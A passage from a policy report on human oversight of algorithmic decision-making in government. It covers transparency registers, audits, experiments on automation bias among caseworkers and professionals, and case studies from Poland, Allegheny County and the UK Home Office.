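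Coverage is lowest where the standard is voluntary. By June 2026, *Algorithmic transparency records* listed nine councils as publishers, while England alone has more than 300. Police forces had submitted two records, according to *Response*, an official reply to a request for information. One was for a domestic abuse risk tool in Hampshire and Thames Valley, and the other was for an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions in the West Midlands. A housing benefit claimant cannot tell whether a council missing from the register has no algorithmic tools or has a fraud score that it has chosen not to disclose.

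### What the records show about the official's role

A full ATRS record has separate fields for what information the tool gives staff, how often they use it, how people review its output, what training they need and how the public can appeal. Several of these correspond to the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement. The template has no specific question about how long a review takes or how often reviewers override the tool.

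The government published a batch of records in December 2024. It said they show how trained staff remain behind the final decision whenever civil servants use algorithms to make quicker decisions, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*. The short descriptions in the register's index suggest that "behind the final decision" can cover very different jobs.

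One tool in *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* summarises referrals about people who might be barred from certain work. It links each main point to the source document to help caseworkers navigate the evidence. Caseworkers can therefore check the summary, whereas an official who sees only a fraud score has no way to check it. But a busy caseworker may open only the linked documents and miss something the summary left out.

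The Department for Work and Pensions has a tool for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Its description, "Risk assessment of Universal Credit Advances for fraud prevention", does not indicate who acts on the assessment. A claimant would have to open the full record to find out whether a person looks at her case before the department refuses the advance.

Other tools sort cases before an official sees them. Another page of *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a "semi-automated" system that uses applicants' declarations about themselves to estimate how complex a visitor visa application is likely to be, then routes it accordingly. An official may decide every application, but if those rated simple go to staff with less time for each, the software has already influenced how closely they are examined. The same page lists a council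 tool that checks whether households qualify for a larger waste bin. Its description calls this automated, and there is little reason to object. The tool checks a minimum threshold in the council's policy, so it may not count as making a decision under the ICO's draft guidance.

Suppose the council with the fraud score voluntarily published a record stating that a trained official reviews every flagged claim before payment stops. That statement could be true whether the official spent 63 seconds or 15 minutes on each claim. Readers could tell the difference if the record also included the staff hours spent on review and the override rate, both of which the council should already have.

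### Lists compiled by outsiders

Public Law Project, the charity that opposed the 2025 Act's changes to automated decisions, keeps its own register of government algorithms, compiled from freedom of information requests, official documents and journalism. At its launch in February 2023, the register contained more than 40 tools, when the government had published six records.

The two registers are good for different purposes. The charity can list tools that a department would rather not discuss and note where the department has refused to explain something. But it relies on the information it can extract, so it may know that a tool exists without knowing how staff use the output. The department can explain that use in an ATRS record, but it chooses the wording. A tool that appears only in the charity's register is a useful lead, although it might be a pilot, a retired system or a tool outside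 the standard's scope.

Canada has a similar gap. In April 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested. The government's portal held 18 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 285 cases, because many of the tools don't help make decisions about people and others may be old enough to be exempt from the directive. Some omissions were harder to excuse. The Globe and Mail reported in 2021 that the Department of National Defence had used two AI services in hiring without completing an assessment. Since November 2025 the federal government has also published a register of more than 400 AI systems, which outsiders can compare with the assessments on the portal.

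Official lists can also miss a tool because a contractor or another level of government runs it. New York State's AI inventory omits the children's services office, although the office has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, as News From The States reported. It also leaves out chatbots at at least seven county social services departments, which people deal with when they apply for benefits.

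### Australia's transparency statements

Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a website that checks the statements daily, listed 112 of 126 agencies as having published one, three as not yet having done so and 11 as exempt. The 112 agencies were 97% of those required to publish, although deciding which agencies are exempt involves some judgment, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*.

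ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a study led by University of Sydney researchers, who found that many departments and agencies had published AI transparency statements that were hard to find or contained little meaningful information.

The promises about human involvement also vary more than they first appear to:

- The industry department states that it does not use AI to make decisions affecting people "without human oversight" (APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* reproduces the text). A manager who can switch the software off would satisfy this.
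- Home Affairs goes further and rules out administrative decisions by AI without human review, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. It also discloses that it uses SmartGate, the automated passport gates at airports. The gates let most travellers through without an officer stopping them, so the promise is presumably about unfavourable outcomes.
- The social services department promises that a person checks every AI output before anyone acts on it.

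The last of these is the strictest, but APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* notes that the department's compliance table marked most of the government's mandatory requirements as "In development", with due dates running to December 2026. The department promised universal checking before it had finished the arrangements that would show whether the checking happens. All three statements cover only AI, so an agency could keep its promise and still let conventional software decide benefit claims, as Australian social security law allows.

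### What auditors found

An auditor can ask for documents that a public body would not publish. An audit reveals more if the auditor tests the system instead of only checking the paperwork.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the AI inventories of 23 large agencies in 2023. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but only five of the 20 agencies had given complete information on each use, and the auditors found gaps or errors in the other inventories. The next full set of inventories, at the end of 2024, listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies classed 227 of these as affecting rights or safety. Each agency classifies its own systems, and the classification determines which ones need the extra safeguards, including human oversight. Under the current memorandum, agencies must also publish a summary of any waivers.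 A claimant may learn more from a waiver than from the inventory, because the waiver identifies a safeguard that the agency has decided to do without.

Auditors in New South Wales examined ten agencies and 15 AI projects. Agencies had assessed 13 of the projects under the state's AI assessment framework, and the other two predated it, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. The framework does not require agencies to go back and assess older systems. However, four of the projects had no assessment of cyber risks, and only half of the agencies had reviewed their risk management for AI. A completed assessment shows only that staff considered the risks at one point in time.

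New Zealand's government commissioned an independent review of its Algorithm Charter after the first year. The consultancy Taylor Fry reported in December 2021, relying largely on what signatories and outside experts told it. It found almost universal support for the charter, but some agencies lacked the people or money to apply it fully. The charter is easy to support because it lets each agency decide which of its algorithms are risky enough to be covered. The review did not test whether officials corrected wrong results.

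The Netherlands has the most informative audits. Its national algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, includes a field on human intervention, so readers can at least see what role each body claims for its staff. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out. They reported 433, of which only about 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The auditors' total showed how much was missing from the register, which nobody can measure in Britain.

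In an earlier audit, in 2022, the same court examined the governance, privacy, data quality and IT security of nine government algorithms in detail. Six failed at least one basic requirement. The sample was small and not random, so the result can't be extended to Dutch government as a whole. But it shows that an algorithm can be in official use, with staff responsible for it, and still fail basic checks.

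### The ICO's finding on human involvement

In its draft impact assessment of March 2026, the ICO found "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" among organisations that automate decisions. This is the most direct official statement on the subject in Britain, but it is based on little evidence.

The conclusion rests mainly on the survey of organisations using AI, in which 84% reported checking automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. By their own account, then, about a fifth of those that check do so only lightly. The ICO acknowledges that not all of this AI makes automated decisions. The recruitment research it cites concerns public opinion of automated hiring, and its audits of recruitment tools mostly found problems with bias, accuracy and excessive data collection. None of this measures what happens in a benefits office. The ICO's finding that some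 employers made solely automated decisions without realising it supports the conclusion better, though it too concerns recruitment.

The figures also depend on what organisations call their systems. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, but the ICO suspects that many others describe their systems as "decision support". In finance, a Bank of England survey found that 55% of AI uses involved automated decision-making, though only 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank's survey must have counted many systems in which people take part, whereas the ICO uses the term only where nobody is meaningfully involved. A council that called its 63-second approval "decision support" would be left out of a survey like the first but counted in one like the Bank's.

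As part of its AI strategy, the ICO has committed to obtaining assurance from central government departments that they use automated decisions fairly and with appropriate oversight. It has the power to demand evidence beyond a department's description of its oversight, such as system logs, which would record how long each case was open on the reviewer's screen and what the reviewer changed.

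## Experiments on people who review algorithmic advice

The system logs that the ICO can demand would show how long an official kept each file open, but not whether the official could have recognised a wrong flag. Researchers have tested this ability in experiments with benefits caseworkers, bank staff and recruiters, and with thousands of paid volunteers online. Participants missed many errors and also rejected much correct advice.

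### The assumption behind 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. He sorted them by what they ask of the human:

- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that software takes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
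- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's directive is one of these, but ten concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful". They include guidance from the ICO and the Article 29 Working Party.

The first of Green's two objections to these policies is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages token approval. Staff with real discretion do override the algorithm, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. The documents that ask for meaningful input do not define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers need the power to disagree, must understand the system and must consider all the relevant information. Green argues that the first two rarely improve decisions and that the third is very hard to achieve.

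Part of this objection is out of date. Since the SCHUFA ruling in the EU and Article 22A in Britain, a token approval no longer exempts a decision from the rules. But the rest of the objection also applies to the ICO's five draft criteria, because they mostly expand on the same three components.

Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes poor systems look acceptable. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's chance of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because courts have no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and if a score does change sentences, someone has to show that it changes them for the better.

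The same applies to the council with the fraud score. Its managers bought software whose flags are wrong seven times in ten, and the approval button lets them tell critics that an official decides. Green thinks this would be a problem even if the official were good at the job, because attention would shift from the managers' choice of software to the official's handling of each case. That is a political argument that no experiment can settle, but the first objection is easier to test.

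### Following wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose setting most resembles a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so that they could vary the number of wrong ones from none to 21.

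Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right. The table covers the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. The last column gives the share of suggestions that would have to be right before the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice. It is a rough calculation from the other three columns.

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the advice |
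|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | About 80% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | About 55% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | About 15% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | About 35% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where supporters of human oversight would hope caseworkers could spot mistakes. Three-quarters of caseworkers could answer these questions unaided, yet most of those who saw a wrong suggestion got the answer wrong. There were only four easy questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is the same for the medium questions.

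The council's flags are right 30% of the time, below the break-even point in every row except the one for hard questions. The comparison is loose, because deciding whether to stop a payment is a different task from answering a quiz about rules, but it suggests that an official might judge straightforward claims better without the score.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was nearly zero (0.04). On average, they reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. They also did not spend extra time checking, as the median time per question was about 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

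The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even though they dealt with it over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked.

Earlier work on criminal justice produced similar results. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to predict how likely defendants were to fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw a machine-learning risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the score alone, and the workers could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or of the score.

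Even accurate advice can distort a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 members of the public simulate decisions on pretrial release and on government loans for home improvements. Besides risk, a judge making such decisions has to weigh the defendant's liberty, and a loan officer has to weigh the applicant's need. Participants who saw risk scores gave risk more weight. A council official who sees "fraud score: 84" at the top of the screen may likewise think less about whether the claimant can pay her rent next week.

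### Rejecting right advice

More accurate chatbots helped caseworkers only up to a point, as would be expected if caseworkers follow about 70% of suggestions whatever their quality. Chatbots that were 96–100% accurate raised the caseworkers' scores to 76%, though copying every suggestion would have given them nearly full marks. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The researchers call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

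For the most accurate chatbots, then, human review introduced far more errors than it removed. Adding a person to an accurate system can make the results worse, a possibility that hardly any of the rules on human oversight mention. This doesn't mean that the caseworkers should have simply followed the chatbot's advice, because they had no way of knowing how accurate their chatbot was.

The largest study of professionals, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found even more resistance to advice. The researchers, most of whom work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants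 were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the others saw grades from an AI system. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but those with AI support earned no more than those without it.

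People sometimes reject good advice because they worry about how it would look to accept it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which online workers, hoping for a longer contract, categorised images with the help of AI recommendations. Those who knew an evaluator would see how much they relied on the AI accepted about 14% fewer recommendations and were less accurate. They feared that agreeing too often would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

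### Overriding unevenly

An official could have a sensible override rate overall and still be lenient mainly toward certain people. In *Disparate Interactions*, participants who saw the risk scores raised their estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. They reacted differently to the same kind of score depending on the defendant's race, so testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed the problem.

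Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. To measure automation bias, the researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Selective adherence is a tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

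They found no automation bias in any of the three. However, they tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, which would not detect people who follow wrong advice from both equally. The result therefore does not contradict the Los Angeles experiment, where the caseworkers had no human adviser for comparison.

The results on selective adherence were mixed. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not differ significantly between predictions made by an algorithm and those made by an expert. It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the childcare benefits scandal had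 just broken. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how long such alertness lasts.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment was also mainly about discrimination. A fair version of its AI ignored gender and nationality, while a discriminatory version used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals followed the two versions equally often. Without AI, their choices favoured women somewhat. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory version it turned into a preference for men. The fair version did not reduce the bias over nationality.

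The discriminatory AI had this effect even though the professionals followed it only weakly and the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it, so they added their own bias to the system's. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

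Reviewers sometimes copy an algorithm's bias almost completely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signalled their race. When the simulated AI was severely biased, participants followed its choices about 90% of the time, far more often than in the European study, perhaps because the candidates were so evenly matched that participants had little reason to disagree.

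Uneven overrides can also affect the software itself, because many organisations retrain their models on past decisions, including those that staff have changed. In one experiment on models that keep updating, people with the power to override slowed the correction of discriminatory models and made some initially unbiased ones discriminatory. A council that retrained its fraud score on its officials' decisions would run the same risk.

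### Why a high override rate proves little

Regulators' guidance reasonably treats constant agreement with a system as a warning sign, but frequent disagreement is not necessarily a good sign. Suppose the council's official overrides 70% of the 400 flags, exactly the share that is wrong, but picks them at random. Of the 280 honest claimants, 196 keep their money and 84 lose it. Of the 120 fraudulent claims, 84 continue and 36 stop. In total, 168 of the 400 decisions are wrong.

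The rate also doesn't show who bears the errors. If the honest claimants belong to two groups of 140, the official might release 119 in one group and only 77 in the other. The total is still 196, but three times as many people in the second group wrongly lose their benefit.

Telling good overrides from bad ones requires knowing the right answers. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing advice, students received eight suggestions about their proposals, four of which the researchers had made sound and four flawed. This design lets researchers count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. A council could use claims it has already investigated as the simulated anomalies that the EDPS recommends.

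Managers who set a target for overrides would probably make things worse. The image-categorisation experiment suggests that people who know someone is watching their agreement rate will reject more advice, including good advice. Green argues that if an authority expects its staff to override a system constantly, it should improve the system or stop using it. That clearly applies to the council, where seven in ten flags are wrong.

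### Which remedies helped

Explaining an algorithm's output is the most popular remedy, but its results are among the weakest. According to Green, studies have found that explanations do not help people use algorithms better and can make them trust wrong recommendations more. Showing people how a model works can also make them less able to notice its mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but the discriminatory AI still influenced their choices.

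These results concern explanations given to reviewers, who usually know only what the screen shows about a case. An explanation given to the claimant may work much better, because she can recognise mistakes about her income that a reviewer cannot.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a risk score, and Green cites the study as evidence that making a preliminary prediction can improve results. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with three ways of making people think: deciding first, waiting for the advice to appear, or clicking to request it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and participants tended to dislike the ones that worked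 best. Deciding first would also lose the council most of the time it hoped to save, because an official can't form a view of a claim without reading the file.

Another approach is to withhold uncertain predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients described in written cases. They were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions. When uncertain predictions were withheld, accuracy recovered to 64%. But clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI, apparently because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. In a fraud unit, officials might similarly assume that a claim without a score is safe. That would harm fewer people than a wrongful suspension, though it would let some fraud through.

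*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had to press an extra button to see a language model's answers to certain questions. They looked at fewer answers, but the button also changed their behaviour on topics where it didn't appear.

Warnings and training help somewhat. In an experiment on personnel selection, decision-makers checked the underlying data more thoroughly if they had received specific information about system errors, but not if they had only been reminded of their own responsibility. Government guidance often stresses that the official is accountable but rarely gives the system's error rate. In the University of Washington study, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. Green notes that training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

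Deliberately inserted errors have mostly been used for training. In a 2008 laboratory study of a simulated control room, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more carefully, but sometimes still followed a wrong diagnosis after checking it.

None of these experiments shows how much time an official needs. The waiting method in Buçinca's study delayed the advice by seconds, and the Los Angeles caseworkers could take as long as they liked but chose to spend less than a minute. Extra time probably helps only if the official can use it to look beyond the score, for example by reading payslips or phoning the claimant.

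### Green's alternative: institutional oversight

Green wants governments to prove that a system works with its human reviewers before they use it, a process he calls institutional oversight. He does not want them to remove the reviewers and leave decisions to the software.

The agency would first check whether the use is one that no government should allow. Many campaigners put police facial recognition in this group. It would then ask how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may lower the quality of decisions. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. The council's fraud score belongs in this category. In mixed cases, Green would leave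 the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

The research would start with ordinary people in a laboratory, because such tests are quick and harm nobody. The agency would then repeat the tests with the staff who will do the job and plan how to monitor overrides after launch, including whether staff treat racial groups differently.

Finally, the agency would publish its case and could not start until the public or an elected body had approved it. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For national agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency must publish a proposal and respond to comments.

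This proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency. In Canada, a person must make the final decision at Level III, but the department doesn't have to show that the person improves it. At the time, Green knew of no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before launch. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine have since argued that the EU's AI Act should require such tests.

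One weakness is that public approval could legitimise a poor system just as an approval button does, since councillors who vote for a fraud score may be reluctant to admit later that it was a mistake. Another is that leaving decisions to people by default also has risks. The Los Angeles caseworkers got half the answers wrong without a chatbot, and even the worst chatbots raised their average score by 8 percentage points. An agency that used no chatbot until it had finished its research would leave some clients with wrong advice in the meantime.

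### Replies to Green

One reply is that oversight can serve dignity and responsibility as well as catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in a broad sense that includes accountability and empathy. Experiments that count correct answers don't measure whether a claimant felt heard, so they can't show that oversight fails in this respect.

This reply does not apply to the approval set-up, in which the claimant never hears from the official. It also does not answer Green's criticism of most policies, because governments usually present human oversight as protection against mistakes.

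A second reply is that the results depend heavily on the design. The gain in the Los Angeles experiment ranged from 8 to 27 percentage points depending on the chatbot. Asking people to decide before they see the advice works better than giving them explanations. In practice, people sometimes catch errors, as child welfare staff have done with mistaken risk scores. Green accepts much of this and says it is an open question how far better design can improve oversight. He doubts that better design can solve the problem, because staff would still have to correct software that is meant to outperform them.

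That argument is strongest when the reviewer has the same information as the software. It is weaker when an official phones the claimant about her shifts, because the official can learn information the software lacks and so doesn't have to be better than the software at predicting fraud from declared income.

In 2024 the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. The first two resemble the ICO's criteria. The other two are less familiar in law but matter in practice. A tired official on the 300th flag of the day may lack the self-control to keep reading, and an official whose manager praises high suspension numbers may not want to release many claims.

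Conditions like these make oversight easier to plan, but an authority still has to find out whether its own officials meet them. Green's critics are close to his proposal on that point.

### From the laboratory to the benefits office

Green and Chen's participants were members of the public who had never sentenced anyone or decided bail. Green thinks such experiments can reveal some of the ways experts behave. The studies of caseworkers and bankers support this view, because these professionals also followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. But the Dutch civil servants did not show the selective adherence that members of the public had shown, so findings about the public may not hold for officials.

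The Los Angeles experiment may overstate how many errors people would miss at work, for three reasons. Its questions came from common errors in food stamp cases, and the caseworkers said that only about half resembled their daily work. The caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, whereas an official can normally check the rules.

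Other features of the experiment suggest the opposite. The caseworkers answered 45 questions with no backlog, and no client would lose money if they were wrong. Even so, 37% failed a question checking whether they were paying close attention. The researchers kept these caseworkers in the main results because they thought the lapse reflected real working conditions, and the findings were similar when they were excluded.

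Most experiments also end within an hour, but people's reliance on a system may change over months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses this problem and distinguishes trials in real workplaces from those in "contrived and stylized" settings. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by the chatbot's developer and its academic partners, Chen, Esposito and colleagues consider the tool particularly helpful for newer staff. Officials can avoid being misled by a chatbot if they stop consulting it, but the council's official can't avoid the score because it arrives with each flag.

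Randomised trials on real cases are rare. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge pretrial risk scores in a random subset of cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Laboratory findings that scores sway people may therefore not apply to experienced judges deciding real cases. Alternatively, the judge may already have agreed with most of the scores.

Because so much depends on the setting, a council would learn most from testing its own officials. It could take claims it has already fully investigated, hide the outcomes, and have officials review some with the fraud score and some without. The council could then measure how often the score misled officials, how often they rejected a correct flag, and whether they treated some groups differently. If ten officials each spent 15 minutes on each of 40 claims, the test would take 100 hours of staff time,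 the same as reviewing the 400 flags properly once.

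## Records and inquiries from systems in use

A test on closed claims can measure how well officials spot wrong flags, but not what they do in ordinary work with a backlog. Evidence of their everyday practice comes from override figures, internal documents and testimony about systems in use. The findings range from staff almost never changing a result to staff noticing faulty scores without being told of the fault.

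### How often clerks changed a result in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three groups with the help of a scoring system. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated the group. The clerk could accept or change the result, so the tool was formally advisory.

Clerks could change the result, but early statistics cited in *Poland*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they had no time to consider each decision in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

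A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can correct, however good their judgment is. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If reviewers change 0.6% of the results, they correct at most 60 errors and leave at least 940. If only half of their changes are right, they correct 30 results and make 30 others wrong, so the number of errors stays at 1,000.

Such a low rate matters because the people using the Polish system did not think its results were almost always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

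Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, with more points meaning worse prospects. Women automatically got one point. Anyone with more than 59 of the possible 155 points went into the third group, which had no access to the job centres' regular services, such as training. The law provided for some alternatives, but job centres rarely offered them. This may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. They did get free health insurance without having to look for work.

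The override rate may understate the clerks' influence, because they also chose which of the listed answers to record. For example, 4 of a person's 62 points might come from the answer that she had registered mainly to get health insurance. If the clerk instead recorded that she wanted help finding work, her total would fall to 58 and she would move into the second group, which had the widest choice of support, without an override appearing in the statistics. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively determined the decision in many offices, while in some cases staff adjusted it to suit the unemployed person.

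Read literally, a ban on solely automated decisions would not have covered the Polish system, because a clerk confirmed each result. Under the test in the SCHUFA judgment, the ban probably would have applied, since clerks kept the software's result in about 99% of cases and that result determined what help people could get. The government would then have needed a law with proper safeguards, but the law that introduced the profiling gave people no right to learn how the software had assessed them, to challenge its result or to demand human intervention.

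Other institutions ended the system. State auditors found it ineffective and discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the choice of data was a matter for parliament, not for the government alone. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces further discrepancies between the law and the algorithm to decisions made behind the scenes during its development. A clerk with more time could have corrected individual results but could not have changed the questionnaire.

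### When staff noticed wrong scores in Allegheny

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with welfare, the courts and health services. The software labels some of the highest-scoring cases "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate these.

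The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the model, often by recording zeros for families that had a history. The fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study errors that no researcher could ethically have introduced into real children's cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

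| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases in which staff had a choice | About 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |

Staff responded to the tool, investigating 71% of the cases that truly belonged in the mandatory category, up from 58% of similar cases before its introduction. But they also departed from its scores more often when those were wrong, and their choices matched the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the scores they were shown. The later investigations support their judgment. Among investigated cases with a score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the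 others.

Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, and for inflated scores below the top band there was no clear difference. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because a "wrong" score here is only one that differed from what the model would have produced with correct data. Even so, the result is less reassuring for a council with a fraud score, because its official mainly has to recognise inflated scores, which the Allegheny staff found harder.

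De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the original call and could open the underlying records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had time to look. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without a score. It is an open question whether staff who start with the tool would do as well. The tool showed no explanation or inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or it might have led staff to skip the original records.

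The council's official has none of these advantages, except perhaps experience. Article 22 does not apply to an American county, but the county's decisions would probably not have been solely automated under the SCHUFA test, because staff declined to investigate a third of the cases with the strongest label and used information that the software did not have.

### The effort of rejecting a Home Office recommendation

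Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search its records and recommend what immigration action to consider next for a person. The tool lists cases in order of priority, and managers can narrow the list. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

*The Guardian* reported in November 2024, from documents Privacy International had obtained, that UK immigration officials had to write an explanation when they rejected an automated recommendation but not when they accepted one. The charity argued that this encouraged officials to approve recommendations automatically. In August 2025 it submitted *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) to the data protection regulator, with redacted copies of the manuals for managers and caseworkers attached.

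The Home Office disagrees with that description. In a decision on an information request, the ICO quotes the department as saying that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for how many to accept or reject. The department also says that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", was not trained on data, and does no profiling.

The lack of targets matters because pressure from managers was one reason Polish clerks accepted results. But officials can feel pressure even without targets. If each rejection requires a five-minute explanation, rejecting ten recommendations takes about 50 minutes longer than accepting them. The simplest remedy would be to ask for a short reason in both cases. Dropping the explanation would be worse, because the reasons for rejections can show the department which rules to correct.

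Officials do not necessarily approve every recommendation just because rejecting one takes more effort. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the strongest recommendations, but still rejected a third of them. The Home Office could settle much of the argument by publishing its rejection rate and the time officials spend on the recommendations they accept.

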